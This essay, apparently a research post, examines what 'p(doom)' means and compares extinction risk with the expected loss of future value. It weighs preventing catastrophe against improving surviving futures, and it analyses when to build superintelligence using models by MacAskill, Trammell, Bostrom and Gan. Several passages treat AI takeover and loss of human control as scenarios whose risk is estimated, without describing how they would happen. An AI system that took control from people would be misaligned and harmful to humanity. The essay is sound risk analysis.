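A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025 asked people what they meant by doom. It listed eleven scenarios, from a catastrophe of extreme suffering to a world where everyone is much better off but inequality has grown, and asked for the mildest one that would still count. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. The median estimates were 15% for a catastrophe with mass deaths and 15% for disempowerment without them, though only a handful of people answered the question about disempowerment. The median p(doom) was also 15%, as expected if disempowerment doesn't count.

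One participant in the poll gave 15% for mass deaths and 60% for disempowerment without them. This person counted it as doom if AI gently took control and kept humans out of space, even if it made them much richer. Their p(doom) could be as high as 75% on that definition, but would be 15% on the one most other participants used. Another reader thought the milder scenarios were hardly worth asking about, because people who are powerless and in the way will end up dead. For someone who believes that, the choice of definition makes little difference to the estimate.

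No published survey appears to have asked for the expected fraction of the future's value that humanity will lose because of AI. The 2023 survey of AI researchers came closest. It asked about extinction, and also had respondents divide their probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad; 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Converting these answers into an expected loss would require deciding how much an "extremely good" outcome is worth compared with the best feasible one. Priya would call a happy civilisation confined to one star a near-total loss, but many of the researchers would presumably call it extremely good.

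For deaths, at least, estimates at several thresholds have started to appear. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which AI systems predict disasters of different sizes. These range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of the world's population. The systems put the chance that AI causes the largest disaster by 2050 at less than 5%. This implies that AI will kill less than 15% of humanity by then in expectation, and forecasts at higher thresholds could lower that limit considerably. People can also check the forecasts of smaller disasters against events, which is impossible for extinction.

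### Mistaking one reading for the other

Journalists often define p(doom) narrowly and then quote figures that people gave for something broader. Shendruk defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction, then presents a table of well-known people's figures. The table gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but Amodei had described a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Deadlines change too, as when Shendruk repeats Hubinger's estimate for the next decade as a chance of destruction by 2030.

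Public lists of p(doom) estimates can include figures that nobody gave as estimates. One list attributes a p(doom) of 10–90% to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the 2022 passage it cites, Karnofsky was discussing what might happen if someone developed transformative AI very soon. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of a takeover in that situation below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which views about takeover he found overconfident, not estimating the probability of doom in general.

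A p(doom) of 10% that covers only extinction does not imply a 90% chance of things going well, or that humanity will keep about 90% of what it could have had, though listeners may conclude either. In a July 2025 interview, Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, put existential risk at 0–10%. If he meant extinction, AIs could still be very likely to take almost everything beyond the Earth. If he meant existential risk in Bostrom's sense, he was making a much more optimistic claim, which the LessWrong contributor who advised dropping the word "doom" considers unusual.

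High figures cause the opposite mistake, leading people to overestimate the risk of extinction. Suppose the commenter who gave 20–40% for extinction reported a p(doom) of 90% on television, meaning the loss of the cosmic endowment. Viewers would conclude that they were almost certain to die, although the commenter thinks humanity will more likely than not survive. A figure for the expected fraction of future value lost would mislead them just as badly, since an expected loss of 92% is compatible with an 80% chance of survival.

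The contributor thinks people on both sides take advantage of this, and compares it to a motte and bailey, in which someone retreats to a more easily defended claim when challenged. Optimists can retreat to the claim that extinction is unlikely, and pessimists to the claim that humanity will probably be at least moderately disempowered.

This charge goes further than the evidence. The contributor names nobody who has done it on purpose, and confusion would produce the same pattern. Even readers of the contributor's post disagreed about what "doom" means. One took it to mean any existential catastrophe caused by AI. On that reading, a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90% chance of existential catastrophe only if causes other than AI account for the rest. Another thought doom might include a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, which could make it more likely than existential catastrophe.

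A third reader suggested a historical explanation. The people who first worked on these risks cared about the distant future almost as much as the present. Many who joined after ChatGPT made the subject popular, including people at AI companies, give the distant future much less weight. They kept the term but used it for the losses that mattered to them. If this is right, people could misunderstand each other for years without anyone trying to deceive.

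Even an accurate figure can leave out what people need to know. Harford recalls planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. Even a perfect forecast of demand could have left them unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a p(doom) of 50% could mean an even chance of extinction or an even chance of a comfortable life under the permanent control of AIs, and people would prepare for the two very differently.

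The contributor proposes giving separate figures for extinction and existential catastrophe, which includes extinction. One figure is enough at the extremes, because the two probabilities must be close if the chance of extinction is 95% or the chance of existential catastrophe is 2%. Between these extremes, they can differ widely. Someone who reports 20% for extinction and 90% for existential catastrophe gives a 70% chance that humanity will survive but permanently lose most of what it could have had.

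## Choosing between preventing catastrophe and improving surviving futures

Someone who wants the long-run future to go well can try to prevent a catastrophe or to improve the futures in which humanity avoids one. Preventing a catastrophe lowers p(doom) on both readings. Improving surviving futures usually lowers it only when p(doom) means the expected fraction of future value lost, so the choice of reading can affect what people work on.

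In his 2013 paper, Bostrom recommended preventing catastrophe through a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The argument rests on how much humanity could lose. If the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom didn't think the rule was absolute, since people have other moral aims too.

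Following maxipok means minimising P(L > t), the probability that the loss exceeds the catastrophe threshold, so it applies the binary reading to decisions. Under the graded reading, the goal is instead to maximise expected value, which is equivalent to minimising expected loss as long as the benchmark stays fixed.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that Bostrom had shown only that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously. There are many ways to affect that potential, and Bostrom's argument doesn't single out preventing existential catastrophe.

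### Half for certain, or everything on a coin toss

The future that is certain to keep half its potential and the coin toss between keeping all of it and keeping none both have an expected value of 0.5, so Karl, who maximises expected value, is indifferent between them.

Ines follows maxipok, so her choice depends on whether she considers keeping half of the future's value acceptable. If she does, she takes the certain half, because it guarantees an acceptable outcome and the coin toss gives only a 50% chance of one. Bostrom would presumably do the same, since he counts achieving "a reasonably large part" of what was possible as a success. But if Ines thinks an acceptable future must keep at least 60% of the value, the certain half is too little, and she has to toss the coin and risk everyone's life.

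Even if she accepts half, maxipok commits her to strange choices. She would prefer a guaranteed half of the best feasible future's value to a gamble with a 99% chance of all of it and a 1% chance of extinction, although the gamble has almost twice the expected value.

People who dislike risk also prefer the certain half to the coin toss, but their aversion need not be as strong as Ines's. Suppose Vera judges a future by the square root of the number of good lives in it. To her, half the lives are then worth √0.5, or about 71%, of what all of them are worth, while the coin toss is worth 50%. She would take the gamble if the chance of getting everything were above 71%.

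Vera's preference also changes what she should report as her expected loss. To her, a certain future with half the lives is as good as a 71% chance of one with all of them, so the first is worth 0.71 on MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, and she loses 29% rather than 50%. That figure already reflects her dislike of risk, so she shouldn't count it again when choosing between gambles.

MacAskill has some sympathy for Vera's position. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion, he considered swapping a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. The gamble doubles the expected size, but he thought taking it would be problematic. He added that the rival views are problematic too, and that he had no theory he was happy with. Another participant, Lukas Gloor,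 liked the guaranteed utopia because it lets existing people carry on with their lives, and many of them don't want anything that requires a galaxy.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi give a more realistic case in which maxipok conflicts with expected value. Terrorists could soon have bioweapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would make authoritarian control permanent and lower the value of all future civilisation by 5%. The government is the better choice under maxipok. But if the future would otherwise be worth F, its expected value is 0.95F with the government and 0.99F without it, so having no such government gives the higher expected value. Vera would agree with Karl here, because √0.95 is about 0.975, still less than 0.99.

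Because a rule of thumb can survive a few exceptions, MacAskill and Assadi also examine a weaker claim, that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. The world government is a counterexample to this claim too if the decision is important enough, because refusing to form it is better overall but does nothing to reduce the risk. *Against Maxipok* proposes that people concerned with the long term should instead work on "grand challenges", meaning events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand.

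### What a percentage point is worth

Because MacAskill and Trammell's model multiplies S by F, an extra percentage point of S is worth 0.01 × F, and an extra percentage point of F is worth 0.01 × S. With an S of 80% and an F of 10%, the gains are

0.81 × 0.10 − 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.001

0.80 × 0.11 − 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.008

Raising F by one percentage point adds eight times as much expected value as raising S by one point. Preventing a catastrophe gives humanity a future with, on average, only 10% of its potential value, whereas an improvement to surviving futures has an 80% chance of taking effect, the chance that humanity survives.

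MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportions of each problem. The shortfall in S is 20 points, so cutting it by 1% raises S by 0.2 points and expected value by 0.0002. The shortfall in F is 90 points, so cutting it by 1% raises F by 0.9 points and expected value by 0.0072. That is 36 times as much. In general, the ratio is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

The same ratio holds if either problem is solved completely. Eliminating catastrophe would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would gain 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating catastrophe.

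Eliminating catastrophe gains only 2 points, even though catastrophe accounts for 20 of the 92 points of expected loss, because the future that people would then reach is worth, on average, only 10% of its potential value. Recovering the other 18 points requires both preventing catastrophe and improving surviving futures.

The ratios vary enormously across the values that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable.

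| Chance of surviving (S) | Value of surviving futures (F) | Value of a point of F relative to a point of S | Value of cutting F's shortfall by 1% relative to S's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

(In the last row of their table of proportional changes, they give the gains as 0.0001 and 0.9801. These are a hundred times too large, because they are the gains from eliminating each shortfall rather than cutting it by 1%. The correct gains are 0.000001 and 0.009801, and the ratio of 9,801 is right.)

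MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios and settle on a factor of about 100. Someone more pessimistic about survival would get a much lower factor. If S and F are both 10%, for example, both ratios are 1. Preventing catastrophe matters more if someone expects surviving futures to be nearly as good as possible. With an S of 80% and an F of 90%, cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1% is worth more than twice as much as cutting F's shortfall by 1%. The comparison therefore depends on the case for a low F.

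### The worlds that need saving

These calculations assume that a world saved from catastrophe is as promising as any other surviving world. MacAskill and Trammell doubt this, because a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways too.

Take their world that is equally likely to be well run (a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%) or badly run (a 38% risk and an F of 1%). Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if somebody hadn't prevented it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is badly run is now

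(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%

The expected value of the future that this person saved is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Before we knew about the near miss, we would have estimated 10%, so preventing the catastrophe did only about a fifth as much good as it seemed to.

The gain from improving surviving futures hardly changes. In this example, cutting F's shortfall by 1% in both kinds of world gains about 0.0070 instead of 0.0072, while cutting the risk by 1% in both gains only 0.000038 instead of 0.0002. The ratio of the first gain to the second rises from 36 to about 185.

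The size of the discount depends on how an action reduces risk. The discount of four fifths applies to an action, such as a vaccine, that would stop the same fraction of catastrophes in either kind of world, because most of the catastrophes it stopped would be in badly run worlds. There would be no discount for an action that removed one percentage point of risk from each kind of world, because it would save both kinds equally often.

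The saved worlds could also be better than average. MacAskill and Trammell suggest that AI might need surprisingly little computing power. AI would then advance faster, making a takeover more likely, but people could also create more value with the same computers. Anyone who prevented a takeover would probably be in such a world, where survival would be worth more. MacAskill and Trammell find this less convincing than their original argument, but admit that the matter is debatable. They also mention that worlds on the brink of catastrophe may be more prone to threats and vast suffering, in which case saving them might do harm.

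Extinction would also matter less if another civilisation used the galaxies instead. In Tremlett's symposium, Maxime Riché argued that other spacefaring civilisations would claim most of humanity's share and might use it equally well, which could lower the value of preventing extinction by 75% to 90%. MacAskill agreed that this favoured improving surviving futures, though he thought it could reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. The argument doesn't apply to a takeover by AIs that would keep those civilisations out.

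### Whether anyone can improve surviving futures

The expected loss could be 92% without anybody being able to reduce it. People might be unable to gain most of the 72 points that would come from improving surviving futures, or might not know which actions would help.

MacAskill and Trammell deal with this with a framework common among people who compare charitable causes. Scale is the value of solving a given fraction of a problem. Tractability is how much of the problem would be solved by increasing the resources going to it by, say, 1%. Neglectedness is how little people already spend on it, which determines how large a percentage increase an extra pound represents. Multiplying the three gives the good an extra pound would do.

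One rough guess is that improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times more neglected than preventing catastrophe, because most people don't want to die and hardly anyone would pay to have distant galaxies put to their best use. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a disaster that would kill every American is worth over $1 trillion. Some participants in Tremlett's symposium objected that officials use the $10 million figure to choose between much smaller projects, and that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. These objections make the trillion-dollar figure doubtful, but people still care much more about staying alive than about distant galaxies.

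The same lack of interest makes progress harder. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that it may be easier to alert people to a danger they already fear than to make them care about something new. Some improvements would meet opposition. Giving AI systems legal rights, for example, might be right but go against the interests of people alive today. A single company or government can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules for AI rights or for settling space would need agreement among many countries. Work on problems that arise later may also prove irrelevant or come too late. The field of AI safety took many years to build, and superintelligence could arrive before a new field could be built.

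For these reasons, they guess that improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times less tractable, and they say that if their case fails, this is probably why. They don't expect the difference to be much larger. If each doubling of resources solves about 10% of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. They see no sign that improving surviving futures is as hopeless as building a time machine. They are most impressed by the history of AI safety, which they once thought intractable. People made it tractable by doing basic research and founding organisations, often while working on smaller versions of the problem. For improving surviving futures, the smaller versions today include deciding which values to give current AI models and who may mine asteroids.

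From all this, MacAskill and Trammell conclude that improving surviving futures is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as preventing catastrophe. Their own numbers imply something much stronger. They say that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, which leaves their hundredfold advantage in scale. Even if they combine the lowest figure for neglectedness with the worst for tractability, the next pound does ten times as much good when somebody spends it on improving surviving futures:

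100 × 10 / 100 = 10

The opposite extremes give 1,000. For the two to be equally good at a scale of 100, improving surviving futures would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable than preventing catastrophe, well outside their range.

MacAskill says he isn't confident that improving surviving futures comes first because he has doubts about tractability. His caution is reasonable, but it means he doesn't fully trust the range of 10 to 100. Nobody else has grounds to fully trust it either, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. If we also let scale vary across its whole range, from 1.9 to 9,801, preventing catastrophe could be up to five times better than improving surviving futures, or improving surviving futures could be up to nearly 100,000 times better than preventing catastrophe. The estimates are a reasonable argument for finding out whether anyone can improve surviving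 futures, but we can't use them to decide which cause deserves more money.

### The case for putting survival first

In March 2025, the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* asked people to vote on whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by lowering the chance of our extinction than by improving the futures where we survive. The organisers published the final vote as an image in *Best of*, with no totals in the text. Totals would be hard to interpret anyway, because the voters were answering different questions.

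The word "our" caused trouble because a footnote defined it as all intelligent life that originated on Earth. AIs that killed every human and built their own civilisation would therefore count as survivors, and most work on AI safety would count as improving the futures where "we" survive. One voter in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) said the footnote completely changed the statement's meaning and decided to ignore it.

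Estimates of the chance of extinction this century differed just as much. In the symposium, Moorhouse put it far below 1%, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AIs. MacAskill gave 1–5% for reaching a point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, gave about 90% if AI development continued on its current course, because he doubted the AIs would count as life or matter morally. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, by contrast, a takeover by AIs that create almost nothing of value lowers S, so a vote against the statement wasn't necessarily a vote for raising F.

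The arguments are more informative than the vote. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of improving values and institutions could fade over the centuries. MacAskill replied that humanity is considerably more likely to lock in its values or institutions this century than to go extinct. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. If he is right, people alive today may be unable to affect much of the 72 points, however large that figure is.

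Even effects that last may be impossible to predict. In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, Davidmanheim (2025) argued that no one can identify actions that reliably improve the long-run future, because it is too complex and there is too little evidence about how to influence it. This seems to me the strongest objection.

It applies even if lock-in is likely, because people trying to help could lock in something worse. Preventing extinction also has uncertain effects, but it is clear what success would look like.

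Tremlett raised a moral version of this worry on the discussion thread. Visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today, and ours may look no better to our descendants. Preventing extinction leaves them free to decide, and most moral views recommend it. One reply was that if people's values are that unreliable, the future may not be worth saving either. Several voters expected the future to be worse than extinction, often because of the suffering of animals or digital minds. If F were −10%, an extra point of S would lower expected value by 0.001, but an extra point of F would still raise it by 0.008. Improving surviving futures is therefore good whether F is positive or negative, provided people can tell what counts as an improvement.

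Colbourn objected that if superintelligence is close and likely to kill everyone, nobody will be around to benefit from slower work on values and institutions. The AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John answered with an example in which extinction has a probability of 90% and the best attainable future is a thousand times as good as the default one. John concluded that preventing extinction should come first only if it is at least ten times more tractable, but the example implies a factor of about 111. If the default future is worth 1, the expected value starts at 0.1. Preventing extinction raises it to 1, a gain of 0.9, while securing the best future for the worlds that survive raises it to 100, a gain of 99.9.

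Colbourn asked why preventing extinction now would mean losing that thousandfold improvement forever, since the survivors could work on it later. But the value of the default future should already include whatever the survivors are likely to achieve. If they would probably do well, the default is much better than a thousandth of the best, and John's example understates its value. Colbourn also thought preventing extinction was more than ten times as tractable, but that would not overcome a factor of 111.

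### What an action changes

MacAskill and Assadi give a formula for the good that an action does. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, with catastrophe itself worth 0. If x is the action and b is the baseline of wasting the same time or money, then

EV(x) − EV(b) = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving surviving futures. For the world government, if K starts at 0.1, the terms are 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and 1 × (−0.005) = −0.005, for a net loss of 0.004.

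The gain from an action depends on how much it changes P, the probability of catastrophe, or K, the fraction of potential value that surviving futures achieve. Suppose one project would lower P from 20% to 18%, and another with the same budget would raise K from 10% to 10.1%. The first would add 0.2% of potential value in expectation and the second 0.08%. Preventing catastrophe is therefore the better use of this budget, even though raising K to 100% would gain 36 times as much as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

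A high p(doom) on the binary reading doesn't by itself make prevention more valuable. If surviving futures are worth 10%, lowering the risk by nine percentage points gains 0.009, whether it falls from 99% to 90% or from 10% to 1%. Removing nine points may be easier when the risk is high, but that needs separate evidence. A high risk does directly make improvements to surviving futures less valuable, because humanity is less likely to survive to enjoy them.

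The graded figure isn't enough to make the choice either. If S were 10% and F were 80%, instead of the reverse, the expected loss would still be 92%, but a one-percentage-point increase in S would be worth eight times as much as the same increase in F.

Many actions affect both the chance of survival and the value of surviving futures. jackva objected to the whole debate, arguing that few projects predictably help with only one of these aims and that debating it in public could put off potential allies. A participant in Tremlett's symposium struggled to think of important examples, since a more careful transition to superintelligence would make both extinction and bad surviving futures less likely. The difference was clearer for narrower projects, such as protection against asteroids, which is almost entirely about survival, and work on the rights of digital minds, which is mostly about what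 happens afterwards. If a project raised both S and F by one percentage point, from 80% and 10%, it would add 0.001 to expected value through survival and 0.0081 through better futures, so counting only the fall in the probability of catastrophe would miss almost nine tenths of the benefit.

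## Deciding whether and when to build advanced AI

To decide whether to halt AI development, a government that could do so would need to know more than that p(doom) is 20%, or that the expected loss of future value is 92%. It would also need to know what those figures would be if people waited.

Suppose that building advanced AI now gives humanity an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss (S) and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one (F). A ten-year delay would raise S to 85%, because researchers would have made AI safer, and F to 12%, because people would have had time to agree on matters such as the treatment of digital minds. The expected value of the future is then

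0.80 × 0.10 = 0.080 if people build now

0.85 × 0.12 = 0.102 if they wait

Of the 0.022 gain, 0.005 comes from better odds of survival alone and 0.016 from better surviving futures alone. The remaining 0.001 comes from combining the two, because the additional surviving futures are also better.

The delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 15% and the expected loss from 92% to 89.8%. That 2.2-point reduction in expected loss raises the expected value of the future by over a quarter, from 8% to 10.2% of its potential. The delay would not prevent the remaining 89.8 points of loss, so they are not a reason for it. A delay that changed neither S nor F would not reduce the expected loss, even if that loss were 99%.

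As with the permanent world government, the two readings can favour different choices. If governments could enforce the delay only through lasting surveillance, S might rise to 85% while F fell to 9%. Someone following maxipok would still wait, although the expected value would fall to 0.0765.

How much a delay raises S depends on what people do with the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, as AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost everything. Each advance in capability adds risk, however slowly it happens, and so does each month that people spend running a dangerous model. Slowing down alone therefore adds more of the second risk without reducing the first. A delay helps only if safety research makes later models less dangerous.

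In Gan's main scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A lab could instead put all its computing power into safety research at first, then follow its original development path at the original speed. Because computing power quadruples every year, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for that path, instead of half, and can use many of the others for safety. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If the research is less effective, the same protection could take years longer.

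If losing control means losing everything, and F is 10% throughout, Gan's alternative cuts the probability of catastrophe by 67 percentage points but the expected loss by less than 7, from 97.5% to 90.8%. Both figures measure the same improvement, which nearly quadruples the expected value of the future.

### If the distant future matters most

If value is proportional to the resources people put to good use, as Priya thinks, delay directly loses very little value, because the expansion of the universe carries only a few galaxies out of reach while people wait. The person who wrote the December 2025 poll on the meaning of doom estimated that a month's delay loses about one part in a trillion of the future's value. At that rate, raising the chance of survival by about one in ten billion would justify a ten-year delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project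 proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The lost galaxies would give Priya almost no reason to object.

She should worry more about other dangers while she waits. Suppose these dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance each year of permanently ending civilisation. Over ten years they would lower the value of waiting from 0.102 to about 0.101. This loss is small compared with the gain from waiting, but millions of times larger than the loss of galaxies.

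In a 2021 model by D. Binder, which considers only survival, the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from another year's work has fallen to the yearly risk from other dangers. On the graded reading, the gain to compare with that risk is the growth of S × F, so it could be worth waiting for better institutions even after AI had stopped getting safer.

A pause might also never end. If permanently giving up advanced AI would confine humanity to Earth, Priya would count that as losing almost everything. Waiting would then be worse than building now if the pause had more than a 22% chance of becoming permanent, since 0.78 × 0.102 is about 0.080. She should be willing to wait a very long time, but also to accept an enormous risk if the only alternative is never to build. Jonas, who thinks value levels off, might prefer never to build. If people could create a happy civilisation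 around one star without superintelligence, he would already have most of what he wants from the future and little reason to risk it by building superintelligence.

### If the people now alive matter most

A delay looks much worse to someone who cares only about people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines the choice from this point of view, setting aside the future generations that dominated his earlier work. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

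He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on curing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest risk that would still increase life expectancy would be 33%.

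Bostrom uses P(doom) to mean the probability of human extinction, but he adds in a footnote that it could more generally be the expected fraction of the population killed. This second reading is graded, but it counts deaths instead of lost potential. A person's life expectancy is the same whether there is a 30% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that a randomly chosen 30% of people die.

One LessWrong reader objected that, by this calculation, killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives would be as good as a 97% risk of extinction, yet nearly everyone would find it monstrous. The killing would even be the better option if future generations mattered at all, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he was calculating when a launch increases life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people might be worse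 than allowing a technology to develop, even if the results were the same.

Next, Bostrom lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. His solution implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

or immediately, if it is already lower. This level depends on how fast the risk is falling, not on how high it was at the start.

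| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is slow, people die faster than the risk falls, so waiting to build advanced AI is worthwhile only if the initial risk is very high. Fast research removes most of the danger during a short wait. The longest waits are worthwhile when research progresses at an intermediate speed.

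The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. Suppose a delay would lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%. It would increase life expectancy if at least 94% (0.80/0.85) of the people alive today lived to see the launch. The delay could therefore last about eight years at the actual death rate, but only about two and a half at Bostrom's. The ten-year delay that Priya would welcome is slightly too long for someone who counts only people now alive.

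Bostrom also considers people who value a year of life less the further away it is. If they discount later years by 3% a year, 1,400 years of life is worth less to them, so they should wait longer to launch. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again.

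The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system is ready to deploy, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts between a few months and a few years. If people could also control how quickly they reached that point, speeding up would often be best.

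He doesn't present this as a policy. A real pause could come too early, become permanent, drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or leave a stock of powerful chips that makes progress explosive when the pause ends. People's interests also differ, since those who are old or seriously ill have much more to lose from a delay than healthy young people.

### What the life-expectancy calculation leaves out

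In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and what people actually want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should risk other people's lives in this way, even to raise life expectancy, without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom doesn't discuss.

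In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made a related objection that doesn't depend on giving weight to future people. He argued that people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting only their own years of life leaves these wishes out. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thought concern for children would favour waiting, while concern for ageing parents would favour going faster. He left people's wish for the world's survival to a separate analysis, and said he would not endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics.

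Kulveit's objection is the more damaging one because it applies even if only existing people matter. Its effect on the answer depends on how strongly those people want humanity to continue. One commenter doubted that this wish is very strong, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which respondents, asked directly, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. But people can have few children and still care a great deal about whether humanity continues.

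Another commenter pointed out that superintelligence could lead to something worse than death, because whoever controlled it might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, and that each of the 1,400 years in servitude would be as bad as a good year is good. The highest risk of extinction that people could accept without lowering the expected value of their lives then falls from 97% to 57%. The quality of surviving futures therefore matters even to people who don't care about distant galaxies, though they need to consider only how good their own lives would be.

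### Why governments have reason to count deaths

Governments answer to people who are alive now and already have a method for deciding how much to spend on protecting them. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. It counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if one occurred.

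Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value such reductions by what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death, which they estimate mostly from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million per life saved. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of its range, about $7 million, which makes the reduction worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after they discount it heavily because the benefit arrives ten years later. They estimate that measures costing less than $400 billion would achieve the reduction, and that about 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

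This argument requires a probability of mass death, but it doesn't require voters to care about distant galaxies or agree on the best feasible future. Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, such as large cuts to pensions and medical care, for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that voters would reject it. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much, with public support.

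A government using the same method must also count the people who would die during a delay. Under Shulman and Thornley's definition of catastrophe, cutting the risk by one percentage point saves at least 50 million lives worldwide in expectation. If AI would otherwise have prevented every death, a one-year delay would lose 62 million lives. In practice it would lose far fewer, because new treatments need trials and take years to reach most of the world. But the government still can't ignore the delay, as Priya nearly can.

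The method works badly for losses that kill no one. If AIs peacefully and permanently took control of everything beyond the Earth, no lives would be lost, so the calculated benefit of preventing it would be zero. Nor can wages be used to estimate what people would pay to avoid permanent disempowerment, because no job pays extra for that risk.

Shulman and Thornley partly fill this gap by letting governments fund projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. Governments could treat preventing disempowerment the same way. People would probably pay a good deal to keep control of their own countries but much less to keep control of other galaxies. A government that followed their wishes would therefore do little about most of Priya's expected loss, however large she said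 it was.

### How much risk people say they would accept

The December 2025 poll also asked for the lowest p(doom) at which developing artificial general intelligence would be unacceptable. At most seven people answered, and their median answer was 1%. The poll's author gave 80%.

The attitudes behind these answers may be closer than the answers themselves. Most people who took the poll didn't count disempowerment as doom, so 1% was probably the highest risk of mass death they would accept. The author did count it, considered it much more likely than mass death, and thought that disempowered humans might still live well, with AI helping to end poverty and ageing. The 80% therefore mostly reflected a willingness to risk peaceful disempowerment. It was also conditional on people pausing after building artificial general intelligence to reduce the risk before going further.

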